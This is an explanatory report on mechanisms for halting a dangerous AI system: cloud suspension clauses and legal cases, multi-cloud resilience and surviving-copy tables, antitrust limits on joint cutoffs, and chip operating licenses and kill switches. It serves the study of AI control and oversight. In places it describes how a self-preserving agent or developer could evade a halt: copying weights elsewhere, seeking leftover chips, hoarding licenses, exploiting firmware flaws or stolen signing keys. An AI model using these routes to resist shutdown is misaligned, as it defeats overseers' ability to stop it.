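Parler sued the same day and asked for an order restoring its service, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal district court in Seattle refused on January 21. The 30-day period applied to one kind of termination, but other clauses let AWS suspend a customer immediately and end the contract if the customer's conduct had caused the suspension. Parler did not deny that some of its content had broken AWS's rules. Rothstein also found that Parler was unlikely to win its antitrust claim and that the public interest did not favor making AWS host violent content. Parler said it faced extinction, but it had conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm.

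This preliminary ruling did not settle whether AWS had complied with the contract. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued again in a Washington state court. AWS's current agreement gives customers in Parler's position slightly more protection. AWS can still suspend them immediately, but can end the contract for that reason only if the problem cannot be fixed or continues for another 30 days.

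Parler came back in mid-February with a smaller hosting company, SkySilk, after about five weeks offline. A frontier developer would find it much harder to replace a large provider, since few companies have enough accelerators, but a single runaway agent would need far fewer. Parler's posts were also public, so AWS could collect evidence without looking inside the account. It would lack that advantage with most AI systems.

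### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025

Microsoft had much less information when it investigated Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency. In May 2025, after staff protests, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft then opened a second review with the help of an outside law firm.

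The reviewers used Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages. They did not read the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The material they reviewed supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some services to a unit within the ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

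Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and said that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The rest of the military remained a customer. The limited cutoff fits Microsoft's general promise to suspend no more than necessary, although the ministry's own contract may have different terms.

By then the unit appears to have already moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that the Dutch data center had held as much as 8,000 terabytes of them, and that the unit moved them out of the country within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. It is unclear whether they arrived there.

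Journalists' reporting led to this cutoff, not Microsoft's own monitoring. The cutoff came seven weeks after their article, which was long enough to move an enormous archive. A frontier model's weights are a tiny fraction of that size, so a developer that expected a cutoff could copy them elsewhere much faster.

### What a wrongly suspended customer can recover

The most useful remedy is to get the service back. Google promises on the undated help page to reply to most appeals within two business days. A customer can also ask a court to order the provider to restore its service, and Google's terms expressly leave this option open. Parler's experience suggests that such orders are hard to win when the customer has broken the rules, though a customer that had done nothing wrong would have a better case.

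Money is harder to recover. A customer that pays AWS $1 million a month might lose $5 million in sales during a mistaken ten-day suspension. The cap on damages would be about $12 million, but AWS's agreement excludes lost revenue, lost customers and the unavailability of the service. AWS is also allowed to charge fees for the suspension period. At best, the customer might recover the roughly $330,000 in fees for those ten days and the extra cost of renting machines elsewhere, but AWS would probably argue that the exclusions cover those too.

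For a frontier developer, the exclusions matter even more than the cap. If a contract the size of SpaceX's deal with Anthropic had the same terms, the cap would reach $15 billion after a year of full payments. A provider could accept a cap that high only because it would not be liable for lost profits, by far the largest loss for a suspended developer. The cap is also much lower early in a contract, because it depends on what the customer has paid over the previous 12 months.

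Courts do not always enforce these limits. California law governs most of Google's US cloud contracts, and it does not let companies contract out of liability for fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates caps on damages for willful injury, but not caps on damages for breach of contract alone. To avoid the cap, a suspended developer would therefore have to show a wrong beyond the breach itself, for example that a provider with a rival AI laboratory had invented a safety concern to damage the developer's business.

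The liability caps apply only between the provider and its customer. If the suspension also disrupted a hospital that relied on the customer's software, the hospital might try to sue the provider directly. AWS's agreement requires the customer to cover AWS's losses from many third-party claims over the customer's use of the service, but that protection is worth little if the suspension has bankrupted the customer.

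## Stopping a system that runs on several clouds

A suspension clause lets a provider turn off only its own machines, and the largest developers rent from many providers at once. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, Anthropic could keep running its Claude models on machines from Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, though the service would probably be slower and Anthropic might have to turn some users away.

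Running on several clouds matters less when a developer wants to stop its own model, because the developer controls the software on most of the machines. Several providers have to act when the developer refuses to stop the model or has lost control of it.

### Who supplies Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic made $517 billion of computing deals in less than a year, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Much of that capacity will not exist until 2027 or later. The table separates this later capacity from the machines that Anthropic already uses or that suppliers were due to deliver by the end of 2026. Most of the figures come from company announcements: Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, its earlier announcement with Amazon, and a July 2026 press release from the AI chipmaker AMD. *What We Know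 About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far*, a June survey by the trade publication Converge Digest, supplies some of the missing figures.

| Supplier | Chips | In use, or due by the end of 2026 | Promised for later, or with no date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | More than 1 million Trainium2 chips in use in April; nearly 1 GW of new capacity due by the end of the year | Up to 5 GW in all | Anthropic |
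| Google | TPUs | In use; more than 1 GW due during the year | 5 GW, starting in 2027 | Converge Digest; Anthropic |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | More than 300 MW, due within a month of the deal | Part of Colossus 2 | Anthropic; Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | Unknown | $30 billion of Azure capacity, up to 1 GW | Anthropic; Converge Digest |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia | Undisclosed amount, arriving during the year | Option to expand | Converge Digest |
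| Fluidstack | Partly Broadcom's | Sites under construction | $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York | Converge Digest |
| AMD (chips only) | AMD Instinct | Some MI355X chips in use | Up to 2 GW of MI450 chips, starting in the first half of 2027 | AMD |

Anthropic has since turned to smaller clouds too. In August 2026 it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with the newly launched Volta (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026). Later that month, Kobie (2026) described another six-year deal, with Nscale, for 460 MW.

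The deals with published capacities add up to almost 14 GW, about ten times the estimated 1.4 GW that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI. The true total may be lower, because AMD's chips could end up in another supplier's data center. The figures also change between announcements. Broadcom's April filing listed the new TPU capacity as about 3.5 GW, according to heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*, but Anthropic soon described the agreement as 5 GW.

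OpenAI is also spreading its computing across several clouds and types of chips. It added Google as a provider in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. It plans to use up to 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026). Its agreement with AMD is for 6 GW, according to Morningstar's *AMD*, a note for investors. With its planned TPUs, OpenAI would have four families of chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its total capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

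Software written for one family of chips has to be adapted to run on another, so a developer that depended on one supplier's chips would need time to move. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Anthropic (2026) says this makes the service more resilient for customers, but it also makes the model harder for anyone else to halt.

A complete halt would also have to cover the copies of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting these copies would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total computing power.

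### How many copies survive a 99.9% halt

Suppose a developer has 1.7 million H100 equivalents, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and uses them all to run copies of one model. Assume each copy needs 16 of them, though the actual number varies with the model and the chip. If providers halt 99.9% of this capacity, 1,700 H100 equivalents remain, enough for about 106 copies.

| Share halted | H100 equivalents left | Copies still running |
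|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700,000 | 106,250 |
| 90% | 170,000 | 10,625 |
| 99% | 17,000 | 1,062 |
| 99.9% | 1,700 | 106 |
| 99.99% | 170 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 17 | 1 |

Assuming a different number of chips per copy does not change the conclusion much. After a 99.9% halt, 26 copies would survive if each needed 64 chips, and 212 would survive if each needed eight. The location of the surviving chips matters more. Sixteen chips in 16 different buildings could not run a copy at any useful speed, but a halt is more likely to miss a whole cluster at a minor supplier than single chips scattered around the world.

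A halt by only one provider would leave far more computing power available. Shutting down Amazon's Project Rainier campus at the end of 2025 would have left Anthropic with about 690,000 H100 equivalents, enough to run about 43,000 copies on the same assumption.

Whether a shutdown that leaves 106 copies running counts as a success depends on the danger. If members of the public are using a model to plan attacks, a 99.9% shutdown would nearly solve the problem, because the remaining machines could serve only a tiny fraction of OpenAI's billion or so users. But an agent that is trying to keep itself running could carry on and look for more machines with just one copy left.

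### Why training is easier to stop

The same 1,700 chips would be almost useless for training a new frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100 equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If "dozens" means 40, each run would use 25,000. A run that takes three months on 25,000 chips would take almost four years on 1,700, even at the same efficiency per chip. Today's frontier models need much more computing than GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

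The remaining chips would also have to be close together. According to Converge Digest, xAI had trouble linking its main Memphis site to others more than ten miles away. Chips left at several competing clouds would be even harder to combine. A provider that hosts most of a training run can therefore stop it without the others' help, at least for a while.

The developer would still have the copies of the weights that it saved during training. It could resume training from the latest copy at another large site, more easily if it already trains on several kinds of chips. Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so 1,700 chips might be enough to teach an existing model new skills or remove its safeguards.

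### What US antitrust law forbids

To shut down every copy, providers would have to act together, ideally at the same moment, so that nobody had time to move work between clouds. But they compete with each other, and some also compete with the developer they would be cutting off.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). They treat price fixing and similar arrangements as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons, and judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the plaintiff's losses, and each member of an illegal agreement can owe the full amount. The damages cap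 in a cloud contract probably would not protect the company.

A group boycott is an agreement among companies not to deal with someone. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They argued that the copying was unlawful, but the Supreme Court held that even if it was, they were not entitled to organize a boycott. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop claimed that suppliers had agreed with a larger rival not to sell to it. The Court let the case proceed even though the loss of one small shop would hardly affect the market.

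The Court narrowed this rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Since then, courts have been most likely to treat a boycott as illegal per se when the companies have market power or control something the target needs to compete. The narrowing does not help the large clouds much, because a frontier developer cannot compete without accelerators.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defense than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason considers only effects on competition. Cloud companies might therefore argue that a runaway agent harms competition too, for instance by making customers afraid to use cloud services at all.

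Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot rest only on the fact that companies behaved alike. Three providers that read the same news report and separately cut off the same customer have not violated Section 1. But courts can infer an agreement without a signed document or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain demanded certain terms from film distributors in a letter that named all of them as recipients. The distributors went along, and the Court inferred an agreement even without direct evidence that they had discussed the demands with one another.

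Judges also ask whether each company's conduct would have made sense if it had acted alone. Dropping a customer that pays $15 billion a year might not pass that test unless the provider can show that the danger justified it. A provider that plans to act independently should therefore record its own evidence and reasoning before it learns what the others will do.

### Three ways to organize a joint halt

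Suppose Amazon discovers that an agent on its machines is breaking into hospitals. It sends Google and Microsoft the network addresses the agent is using and the credentials it has stolen. Each company checks its own systems and decides for itself what to do. This kind of warning carries the least antitrust risk. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information that helped them avoid fraud by contractors.

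The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing certain information about cyber threats. The exemption would probably cover the hospital example, but it might not cover a warning that a model had done alarmingly well on a biological weapons test, because that is not an ordinary cyber threat. Congress has since kept the law going through short extensions, so a company would have to check that it was still in force.

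Amazon should limit its message to the facts. If it added that it would cut the customer off at noon and hoped the other providers would too, a court might treat the message as an invitation to act together, as in *Interstate Circuit*. Amazon's confidentiality promises could also limit what it may reveal about the customer.

Providers could instead adopt a common standard before any emergency. They might all promise, for example, to suspend an account if its agents are attacking outsiders and its owner has not stopped them within an hour. Courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason, but enforcing a standard by jointly refusing to supply someone is risky. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that gas utilities refused to supply gas for its burner because their trade association had not approved it. The Supreme Court held that these allegations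 stated a valid claim under Section 1.

One of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought a standards organization could handle AI safety under existing law. Another noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. A standard would be easier to defend legally if it covered specific conduct, applied equally to the providers' own AI laboratories and let outsiders judge violations. Leaving each provider free to ignore the standard would make it even easier to defend, but then nobody could count on all of them to act.

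An agreement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to cut off a named developer at a set time would be the most effective way to halt the system, but it carries by far the greatest legal risk. It would be a group boycott by companies that control an essential input, and Google and SpaceX train rival models. The companies could argue that the rule of reason should apply because the cutoff was brief, affected only one model and could not have worked if they had acted separately. No court seems to have ruled on a boycott meant to stop an immediate physical danger, so the argument might succeed, but a company's lawyers could not guarantee that.

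Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause by developers as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the clearest violations of the Sherman Act.

### Getting approval in advance

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The reviews often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, though early in the Covid-19 pandemic the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer urgent health and safety requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Even a week would be too long once an agent was attacking hospitals, so the procedure is better suited to reviewing a standard written in advance. A favorable letter does not stop state governments or private plaintiffs from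 suing.

General guidance would help, but in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among the groups that requested explicit protection for AI safety work. Just Security reported later that year that the agencies had not yet issued guidance on AI security risks.

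Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. It lets the government bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement that serves national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A government sponsor supervises the work. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and the government then publishes the agreement. A provider that cut off a developer could face both antitrust and breach-of-contract claims. Following the agreement would give it a defense against antitrust claims, including private ones, and also against contract claims if it acted during an emergency.

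The government still uses this power. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) approved updated agreements among nuclear fuel companies, covering everything from mining uranium to reprocessing spent fuel. The department calls the protection a "limited antitrust defense" and monitors the companies together with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Energy.

A similar agreement among compute providers could name the official who may declare an emergency, list the contacts at each company and let the companies rehearse a simultaneous cutoff. No such agreement seems to exist, and writing one during a crisis would take too long. The government's agreement on medical supplies for the Covid-19 pandemic took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. Section 708 agreements are also voluntary, so one provider that refused to join could leave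 many copies of the system running.

A valid government order is another solution, because providers that are each legally required to shut off a customer do not need an agreement among themselves. An official's informal encouragement is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for their efforts to raise gasoline prices, even if federal officials had known about and accepted those efforts. A provider that gets a call from the White House should therefore ask for a written order that cites a legal power.

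The Defense Production Act also gives the government compulsory powers, but they may not be suited to a shutdown. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use them to force Anthropic to supply its technology, not to turn it off, as Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

In July 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill to create a specific exemption, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Just Security, it would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI, if their only purpose was to address listed dangers, including a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and prove their good faith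 if someone sued.

The bill would clearly protect a warning between providers, but cutting off an unwilling customer might not count as "assistance" or as coordinating a delay. An earlier amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, defined assistance to include providing hardware, which is the opposite of withholding it. Senators also tried to put a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

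### The rules in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition. It covers "concerted practices", which can include companies adjusting their behavior after exchanging sensitive information, even without an agreement. EU regulators usually treat a collective boycott as harmful by its nature. Companies can still defend an agreement if it produces benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. That leaves slightly more room for a safety argument than US law does, but the companies have to prove their case. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. A US agreement under section 708 would not bind the European Commission, so providers that wanted to halt a model in both places would need to approach the Commission too. It can give informal guidance, as it did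 for medicine suppliers during the pandemic.

### Whether the antitrust risk is overstated

Many antitrust specialists think AI companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that the companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an exemption suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

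Some critics also doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These criticisms concern a broad slowdown of AI development, which would last much longer and affect far more of the market than an emergency cutoff.

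The skeptics are probably right about an agent that is visibly attacking hospitals. Each provider has its own reason to stop the attack and usually a contract that allows it, so providers that received a factual warning and decided separately could halt most copies within hours. Prosecutors would be unlikely to punish companies for that, and a developer that sued would struggle to persuade a court that it had lost legitimate business.

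The legal risk of a simultaneous cutoff is much greater when a model has harmed nobody and its developer insists that it is safe. Each provider would have a weaker reason to act alone, so the cutoff would look more like an agreement. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The filing doesn't settle what the law allows, but it shows that companies cannot rely on regulators' goodwill alone, because private plaintiffs can also sue.

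Fear of antitrust law may hinder companies most before an emergency, when they should be exchanging contacts and planning who would do what. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, would be an obvious place to do this. But its director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust concerns kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the forum, as Just Security notes. Even if members overcame their antitrust concerns, a plan made there would not cover SpaceX's Colossus 1 or a newcomer such as Volta.

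## Disabling chips after they have been sold

Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI computing power, but a chip designer has little control over a chip once a customer owns it. If the cloud companies missed a system, Nvidia could refuse to sell its owner more chips, stop supplying updates and withdraw some licensed software, but the company says it cannot switch off a chip that is already running.

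### What Nvidia, AMD and Google can do today

Withholding new chips is a strong threat while demand exceeds supply. Nvidia now asks neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out accelerators, to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a report in The Information. Nvidia can also take chips back if a neocloud's data center falls behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

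Nvidia could presumably cancel a shipment within a day, but the customer's existing chips would keep working. The cancellation would hurt the customer gradually, as its expansion stalled and it ran out of replacements for broken chips. Operators of large clusters have to replace failed chips periodically, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). If 5% failed each year and the customer could replace none of them, it would still have 77% of its chips after five years.

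Ending updates and support is slower still, because the chips keep running on their existing drivers and firmware (the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions). They gradually become harder to use with new software. Without fixes for faults, they also become less secure, which could make them easier for a rogue agent to take over.

Refusing a software license works only if the customer depends on software that checks for one. Nvidia sells some programs by subscription, but customers can train and run large models with its free CUDA toolkit. AMD publishes most of its equivalent, ROCm, under open-source licenses. A vendor may also be unable to prevent uses that it forbids. For example, some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, in breach of the company's terms.

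Disabling chips remotely would be much faster, but Nvidia told Reuters that its GPUs have no feature that lets Nvidia or anyone else do this, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports. AMD does not appear to have announced such a feature. Google can switch off TPUs in its own data centers because it runs the machines, but it is unclear whether it could disable TPUs in data centers run by others.

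| Control | Who has it | How fast it works | Does it stop installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding new chips | Nvidia, AMD and Google | Immediate for new orders; months or years to weaken a customer | No |
| Ending updates and support | Nvidia, AMD and Google, for chips that others own | Months or years | No |
| Refusing software licenses | Nvidia, for some paid products; AMD hardly at all; Google unclear | At the next license check, if the software has one | Rarely, because free alternatives exist |
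| Remote disable | Google, in its own data centers; no known feature at Nvidia or AMD | Probably minutes | Yes |

### How an operating license would work

Researchers have proposed designing future chips so that they can be disabled remotely. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlines a design in which each high-performance data center chip would have a dedicated security module. The module would block the chip from working unless the chip had genuine, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically.

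Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version. Each license is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The issuer signs the file with a secret private key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The process then has five steps:

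1. The chip starts up and checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks for a license and checks the signature, the chip's identity number and the license number, which must be higher than any it has used before. An owner therefore cannot use the same license twice.
3. If the license passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.
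5. If it finds none, it shows an error message and refuses all work until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample license allows a million billion clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last just under seven days. Letting the license expire does not permanently damage the chip, and the owner can restart it with a new license. The halt therefore lasts only as long as the issuer refuses to issue another.

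A chip can be designed to stop working unless it keeps receiving new licenses. It does not need an internet connection, because its owner could bring each license on a physical drive, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that this kind of dead man's switch is necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in unknown places. If a thief were running a stolen model on licensed chips, the issuer could stop it by withholding new licenses, without knowing where the chips are.

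### What happens when renewals stop

Suppose licenses last 30 days and owners renew them at the last moment, with renewals spread evenly over the month. If the issuer stops renewing, half the chips are still running after 15 days and a tenth after 27. The last chips stop on day 30. If a developer has 1.7 million H100 equivalents and running each copy of its model takes 16, it could still run about 53,000 copies after 15 days. Shutting down 99.9% of its capacity would take until the final hour of day 30.

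A large training run would be disrupted sooner, because its chips have to work in sync. A run on 25,000 chips would lose about 830 on the first day. The operator could regroup the rest and continue, but the run would get slower each day.

Shorter licenses would shut down all the chips sooner, but they would also make accidents worse. The last column of this table assumes that a technical fault stops all renewals for 12 hours.

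| License length | Half the chips stop within | All the chips stop within | Chips stopped by a 12-hour fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 50% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1.7% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 0.6% |

Owners could protect themselves by renewing early, but that would delay a deliberate halt by the same amount. If every chip with a 30-day license renewed when it had 15 days left, a two-week fault would stop none of them, but an emergency shutdown would also stop none for the first two weeks. Petrie suggests licenses that last days, with satellite links or hand-delivered drives in case the network fails.

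The signing key is the other weak point. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licenses, so the issuer could no longer halt the chips by refusing to renew them. Destroying every copy of the key would stop all the chips once their licenses expired, and owners with one-day licenses would have at most a day to respond. Short licenses also make the key harder to protect. An issuer responsible for 16 million chips would sign about six licenses a second if they lasted 30 days, but about 185 a second if they lasted one day. Signing at that rate would probably require an automated system with constant access to the key.

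Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several organizations to approve each license. Requiring several approvals would make theft and misuse harder, but a halt would then require enough of the organizations to refuse. The issuer would also have to stop owners from saving up licenses. An owner with 12 unused 30-day licenses for each chip could keep the chips running for about a year after renewals ended. Petrie would make owners prove that they have used their old licenses before they receive more.

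### Which chips a license could reach

Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that chips already in use could get a basic version through a firmware update within a year. Nvidia's H100 documentation describes two of the necessary protections, which reject altered firmware and prevent a return to older versions. CNAS found that AMD and Nvidia chips already had many of the features its design needed.

The owner would still have to install the update, and few owners would volunteer. Petrie suggests compelling them by law, or making the update a condition of their warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. Nvidia's control over new chips could matter most here, because if it agreed to add licensing, it could reserve its next shipments for customers who had updated their old chips.

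Some owners would try to get around the license. A simple mistake can defeat firmware protections. In 2021, Nvidia limited some gaming chips' ability to mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Petrie warns that if one signed firmware release has a flaw, owners who never install a later version could exploit it indefinitely. CNAS notes that manufacturers generally do not design today's security features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build features that could.

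Petrie's 2025 design would make physical attacks much harder by scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would control some part of the chip's essential work and check licenses independently. An attacker would have to bypass most of the circuits without breaking the parts they control. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

But the design aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. A single copy of a model might need only 16, and a determined attacker might unlock that many. Millions of older chips also have no license check. The 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could run about a million copies, so a rule covering only new chips would leave a runaway system plenty of hardware to use.

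A license also applies to a chip, whatever program it is running, so an issuer that did not know which chips a rogue agent was using would have to stop other customers' work too. The chips would keep working until their licenses ran out. Petrie thinks chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a license, because they might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. They could distribute the licenses while a regulator made the decisions.

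### The dispute over kill switches

In May 2025, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips shipped abroad, mainly to catch smuggling to China. The bill did not require a way to disable chips remotely, but it left room for further measures that could include one, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand for Backdoors in AI Chips*.

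China soon raised the opposite concern. In July 2025, its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The US had just allowed sales to resume, and the regulator wanted to know whether the chips had backdoors, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts. Nvidia denied that they did, and the regulator does not appear to have published any evidence of a backdoor.

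David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded to both governments that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single target they could use to disable equipment around the world. Nvidia's chips also run hospital scanners and air traffic radar. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

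He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 to protect private communications while letting officials decrypt them when authorized. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government's built-in access made people distrust the chip.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The Clipper Chip gave officials a way to read private messages, whereas an operating license can stop a chip without revealing what it is working on. The best-known Clipper flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users encrypt messages without giving the government access. A similar flaw in a license would mainly help owners who wanted to avoid a shutdown. Reber's warning about a single target is stronger, because a stolen or destroyed signing key could affect millions of chips at once.

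Supporters of hardware controls reply that a well-designed system would need neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. CNAS would use it mainly on data center chips, so most scanners and radar systems would not be affected. In a later article, CNAS (2024) points to the Secure Enclave, a module in Apple's phones and laptops that blocks unauthorized software and helps deter theft. Customers accept it because it protects them, whereas an operating license would let someone else stop a machine against its owner's wishes. Reber draws the same distinction between a kill switch and a phone's optional remote-wipe feature.

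In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, that can check a chip's location and report its power use, temperature and faults. The customer installs the software, which cannot change how a chip works. According to Nvidia, it can also verify that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the older H100.

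On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software was then monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused.

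One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 125 miles in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most about 62 miles away. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News cites. The method cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, and it does not show who is using a chip.

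The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's technical staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

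The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense policy bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defense bill as of December 4.

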